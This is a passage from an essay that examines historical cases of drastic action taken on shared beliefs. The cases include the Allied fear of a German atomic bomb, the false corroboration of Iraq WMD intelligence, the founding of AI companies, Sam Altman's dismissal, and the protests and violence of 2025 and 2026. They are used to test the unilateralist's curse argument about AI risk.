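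## Case reports of drastic action on a shared belief

A historical case tests the argument well if it has four features. Several people or organisations could each have taken the step without the others' agreement, they meant it for the common good, they shared a belief that came from common sources, and we can compare that belief with what happened. No case here clearly has all four:

| Case | Could one actor go ahead alone? | Meant for the common good? | Shared belief from common sources? | Belief checked? |
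|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a German atomic bomb | Yes to alert a government, no to build a bomb | Yes | Largely | Yes, and it was out of date by 1943 |
| Iraq's weapons | Yes, for a powerful state | Claimed, but disputed | Yes | Yes, and it was wrong |
| Risky influenza research | Yes | Yes | Shared priorities more than a shared forecast | No |
| Founding of OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, with enough money | Claimed, but disputed | Yes | Partly |
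| Dismissal of Sam Altman | No, it took a majority of the board | Claimed | Disputed | No |
| Hunger strikes | Yes, but at the strikers' own risk | Yes | Probably | Not yet |
| Attack on Altman's home | Yes | Possibly, in the attacker's mind | Possibly | Not yet |

### The German bomb

By early 1939 physicists in several countries could see that splitting uranium might lead to a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to persuade laboratories in America, Britain and France to keep their results secret so that Germany wouldn't build one first. Any one group could defeat the plan by publishing, and in April Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did. Within days, German physicists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives. Here the shared fear of a German bomb was a reason for restraint, and the Paris group apparently felt it less.

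Once war began, the same fear gave Joseph Rotblat a reason to act. He had at first told nobody about his idea for a bomb, but in November 1939 he took it to the physicist James Chadwick in Liverpool. Three days later, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, Chadwick told him that they would go ahead with the research.

Bostrom and colleagues write that Rotblat "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project, but this probably gives him too much credit. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), traces the first push for a bomb to Szilard and Albert Einstein in the United States and to Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain. All four were émigrés of Jewish descent who feared a Nazi bomb. Einstein had signed a letter to President Roosevelt three months before Rotblat spoke to Chadwick, and Frisch and Peierls wrote their own memorandum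 in March 1940. If Rotblat had kept quiet, Britain would almost certainly have started a bomb project anyway, because one person's restraint changes very little when enough others hold the same belief.

These physicists could have reached the same belief independently, because they had read the same papers, and many had worked in Germany and knew how good its scientists were. Makhijani writes that the overriding reason the leading émigrés and their American and British colleagues all joined was that Germany had first-rate physicists who "presumably understood" what fission could do. They were inferring Germany's actions from its capabilities.

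They were partly right, since Germany did have a nuclear project. But by the end of 1942 it had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Allies still feared a German bomb, partly because the physicist Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazis, and sent investigators to find out how far he and his colleagues had got. They had no firm answer until late 1944, almost two years after Germany had reached its decision.

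Rotblat had some evidence of this earlier. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls reasoning that if the Americans needed so long, the Germans were unlikely to get there first. But in an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut, which American difficulties, however great, could not have ruled out.

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at Christmas 1944, once he knew that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Other scientists who had also joined mainly because of Germany stayed. They most often told Rotblat that they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The only source for these motives is Rotblat's own account, given four decades later, but the project plainly continued after the belief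 that started it was gone.

His colleagues couldn't learn from his decision, either. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss it, so he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Even a modest chance of a Nazi bomb may have justified starting the project in 1940. But a group that acts on a shared fear needs to keep checking whether the fear is still justified, and the Allies learned late that theirs no longer was.

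### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had biological weapons and probably had chemical ones. Most of the agencies also believed it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, investigators found no active nuclear programme and no significant stocks of biological or chemical weapons. The WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

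The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq reports that virtually everything US intelligence analysts thought they knew about Iraq's mobile biological weapons factories came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and wouldn't let the Americans do so. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him without checking whether he was reliable. In December 2000, analysts noted that they had only a single source and couldn't confirm what he said. By October 2001, still relying on him, they wrote that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents.

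Three other sources each gave one report that seemed to support Curveball. One was a known fabricator whose report the Defense Intelligence Agency had failed to withdraw. Another took back his story after the invasion, and the third also proved unreliable.

Agreement between countries was just as misleading. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, later recalled that four intelligence services had judged Curveball's reporting credible at a conference in 2001. Britain's foreign intelligence service had no direct access to its source on mobile laboratories, according to the official British review quoted in The Independent's *How 'patchy' intelligence became proof Saddam possessed WMD*.

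Suppose a report of mobile laboratories is three times as likely if the laboratories exist as if they don't. Reports to four intelligence services from independent sources would multiply the odds that the laboratories exist by 81, but if all four services have read the same man's story, the odds are multiplied by only 3, plus a little for any checking the services did themselves. The WMD Commission calls the apparent agreement between reports from the same source "false corroboration". CIA analysts usually couldn't tell whether a series of reports came from one source or several.

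Curveball's stories about biological weapons also changed the minds of analysts who studied chemical weapons. They had been moving towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons, but they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Some analysts also didn't know that the number of satellite pictures of suspected weapons sites had more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, so they mistook some of the extra activity they saw for a real increase.

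The CIA and the Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, but they disagreed about the evidence. The CIA thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, and would not have reached its conclusion without them. The Department of Energy, which knew more about nuclear technology, thought the tubes were for something else but found the remaining evidence sufficient. If the Department of Energy was right about the tubes and the CIA was right that the remaining evidence was insufficient, the conclusion was unjustified. Two people who expect a fast takeoff could likewise each reject the other's reason for expecting it.

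The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear and biological programmes before the 1991 Gulf War, so they later tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. Officers dismissed several sources who said, correctly, that Iraq had no such weapons. People who have repeatedly underestimated AI could overcorrect in the same way.

A few agencies disagreed with parts of the report, and the WMD Commission found that they were at least somewhat closer to the truth. These agencies had access to much the same material as the others, so useful dissent can come from insiders as well as outsiders.

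Shared evidence may not explain all of the agreement. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. But a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2005) objected that the inquiry had not established whether the White House had pushed too hard, and that nobody could therefore tell whether analysts needed more pushing or less. It also noted that a CIA analyst who reported doubts about Curveball after the invasion had lost his post.

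The intelligence didn't settle whether to go to war. Curveball had told his story to Germany's intelligence service, yet the German government refused to join the invasion. Several other governments suspected that Iraq had weapons but wanted inspections to continue. The United States and its allies didn't need the agreement of these governments to invade.

### Influenza research

Armstrong argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that the curse does little harm where society already has good checks. A chemist who is too optimistic about a malaria drug can safely pass it on, because later testing is meant to find side effects. Checks are weakest for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and Armstrong thinks future AI fits all three categories.

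His example of a rare disaster is a leak or misuse of flu viruses that scientists have altered for research. When critics challenged this work, the researchers pointed to internal reviews, to reviews by scientists with "closely aligned priorities" and to the general value of knowledge. A reviewer from the same field can catch one laboratory's carelessness but is less likely to notice if the whole field gives too much weight to knowledge and too little to the chance of a pandemic.

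The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that the reviewers were right. If such work had a 1 in 200 chance of causing a pandemic each year, there would still be a 95% chance of ten years without one.

The same researchers also showed some restraint. In January 2012, leading flu scientists agreed to pause the most disputed bird flu experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. They agreed after intense criticism from outside the field, so the pause doesn't show that they would have stopped without that criticism.

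### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

The founders of both companies argued, much as Rotblat had, that someone else would build the dangerous technology if they didn't. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The two men founded OpenAI with others that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against it.

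Their belief had some of the same sources as the AI safety community's. They had both publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Altman later wrote, perhaps half teasing, that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the person best known for warning about AI, had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind, which Google later bought, get its early funding.

In January 2016, soon after OpenAI was founded, co-founder Ilya Sutskever discussed an essay about a "hard takeoff" with the other founders. He accepted that if OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous might use it to build an unsafe AI, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

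Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic describes its position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier.

The founders were right that powerful AI was coming, but that doesn't show that founding the companies was a good idea. A new company might make its rivals more careful or more hurried. It also gives the next founders more reason to think that powerful AI is coming whatever they do. The wartime physicists were racing a rival that had largely dropped out, but the AI companies have real rivals, which their own fear of rivals helped to create.

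People with similar beliefs have judged these decisions very differently. Yudkowsky has called the launch of OpenAI a disaster for humanity's chances of survival, while other members of the community have gone to work for both companies. Defenders can point to safety research that might not exist without the companies, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

A later episode is closer to the basic form of the curse. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's restraint delayed the release of such a chatbot by a few months at most, because only one company had to decide to go ahead.

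### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In October 2023 Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that compared Anthropic's restraint favourably with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected, and relations worsened. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

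Many people assumed the directors had really acted because they feared imminent superintelligence. Two had links to effective altruism, and a third, Sutskever, led a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Reuters reported that some researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery.

Most of the later evidence suggests that the board did not remove Altman because of a belief about AI. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman withheld information and that the board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But she also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. Directors who think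 their company might build something very dangerous have more reason to worry about a lack of candour, so a belief about AI could have influenced the decision without being the motive.

Whatever their motive, the directors acted by vote, not as lone optimists, but they relied heavily on a common source. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had prepared a 52-page memo for the others, and that most of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The case resembles Curveball only in this reliance on a common source, since nobody has shown that Murati's evidence was false. The directors could still have checked it with more people before acting.

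After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Ilya Sutskever, a board member, signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. He changed his mind about the decision within three days, and his expectations about AI are unlikely to have changed in that time.

### Hunger strikes and violence

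In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They said the companies were racing towards a superintelligence that could kill everyone. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the others did too. Such a halt would require agreement among the companies, so it is closer to the principle of conformity than to unilateral action. The strikes were drastic, but they are a poor example of the curse because a hunger strike mainly puts the striker at risk and leaves the decision with others.

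Two months later the protest group Stop AI said it had expelled one of its founders. It said he had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence, and that others in the group, who shared his fears about AI, had warned the police and AI companies about him.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that the man had threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, and that he was carrying a document he had written about AI and "our impending extinction". The U.S. Attorney's Office announced two federal charges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), and he also faced a state charge of attempted murder. These are allegations, and a document found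 after an attack can show what its writer wanted others to think as well as why he acted.

His connection with organised activism seems slight. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, said he had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). None explicitly called for violence, though moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. The forum may have strengthened his fears, or he may have joined because he already had them.

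The attack raised questions about both PauseAI and Stop AI, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI replied that it uses only peaceful methods, such as petitions and public education. It also warned that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone and without support if they have no peaceful way to express them, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Yudkowsky, who is as pessimistic about AI as almost anyone, has repeatedly argued that violence by individuals would not help. Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026) quotes Altman himself as calling fear and anxiety about AI justified.

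The earlier formula for the value of an act helps explain how people can share a forecast and still reject violence. Attacking an executive wouldn't stop AI development, and it would discredit the people trying to slow it down. The gain, G, is therefore negative even if a takeoff is imminent, so the act isn't worthwhile at any value of p, the probability of a takeoff. Most people also think such violence is wrong whatever it might achieve. A flat rule against it has a further advantage when a community shares an error about p, because the rule doesn't depend on p.

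### The missing cases

A researcher who decides not to publish, or a donor who decides not to fund a new laboratory, usually tells nobody. Rotblat later wrote that he had first kept his idea to himself, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other physicists also kept quiet. We know about Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude because it reflects well on the company. These cases therefore can't show how often people who expect a fast takeoff do something rash. To estimate that, we would need to know how many of them considered a drastic step and dropped it, and how often people without the belief take similar steps.

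The evidence about motives also has gaps. OpenAI's early emails became public during a lawsuit in which each side had reason to choose those that helped its case. The directors who dismissed Altman explained their decision after it had failed.

Investigators also look hardest at beliefs that turned out badly. Both of the beliefs here that we can check properly eventually proved wrong or out of date, but inquiries and memoirs tend to follow wars and weapons, so we can infer little from these cases about how often shared fears are mistaken. The WMD Commission also studied Libya's weapons programmes and judged the agencies' work there largely a success, but far fewer people remember that chapter.
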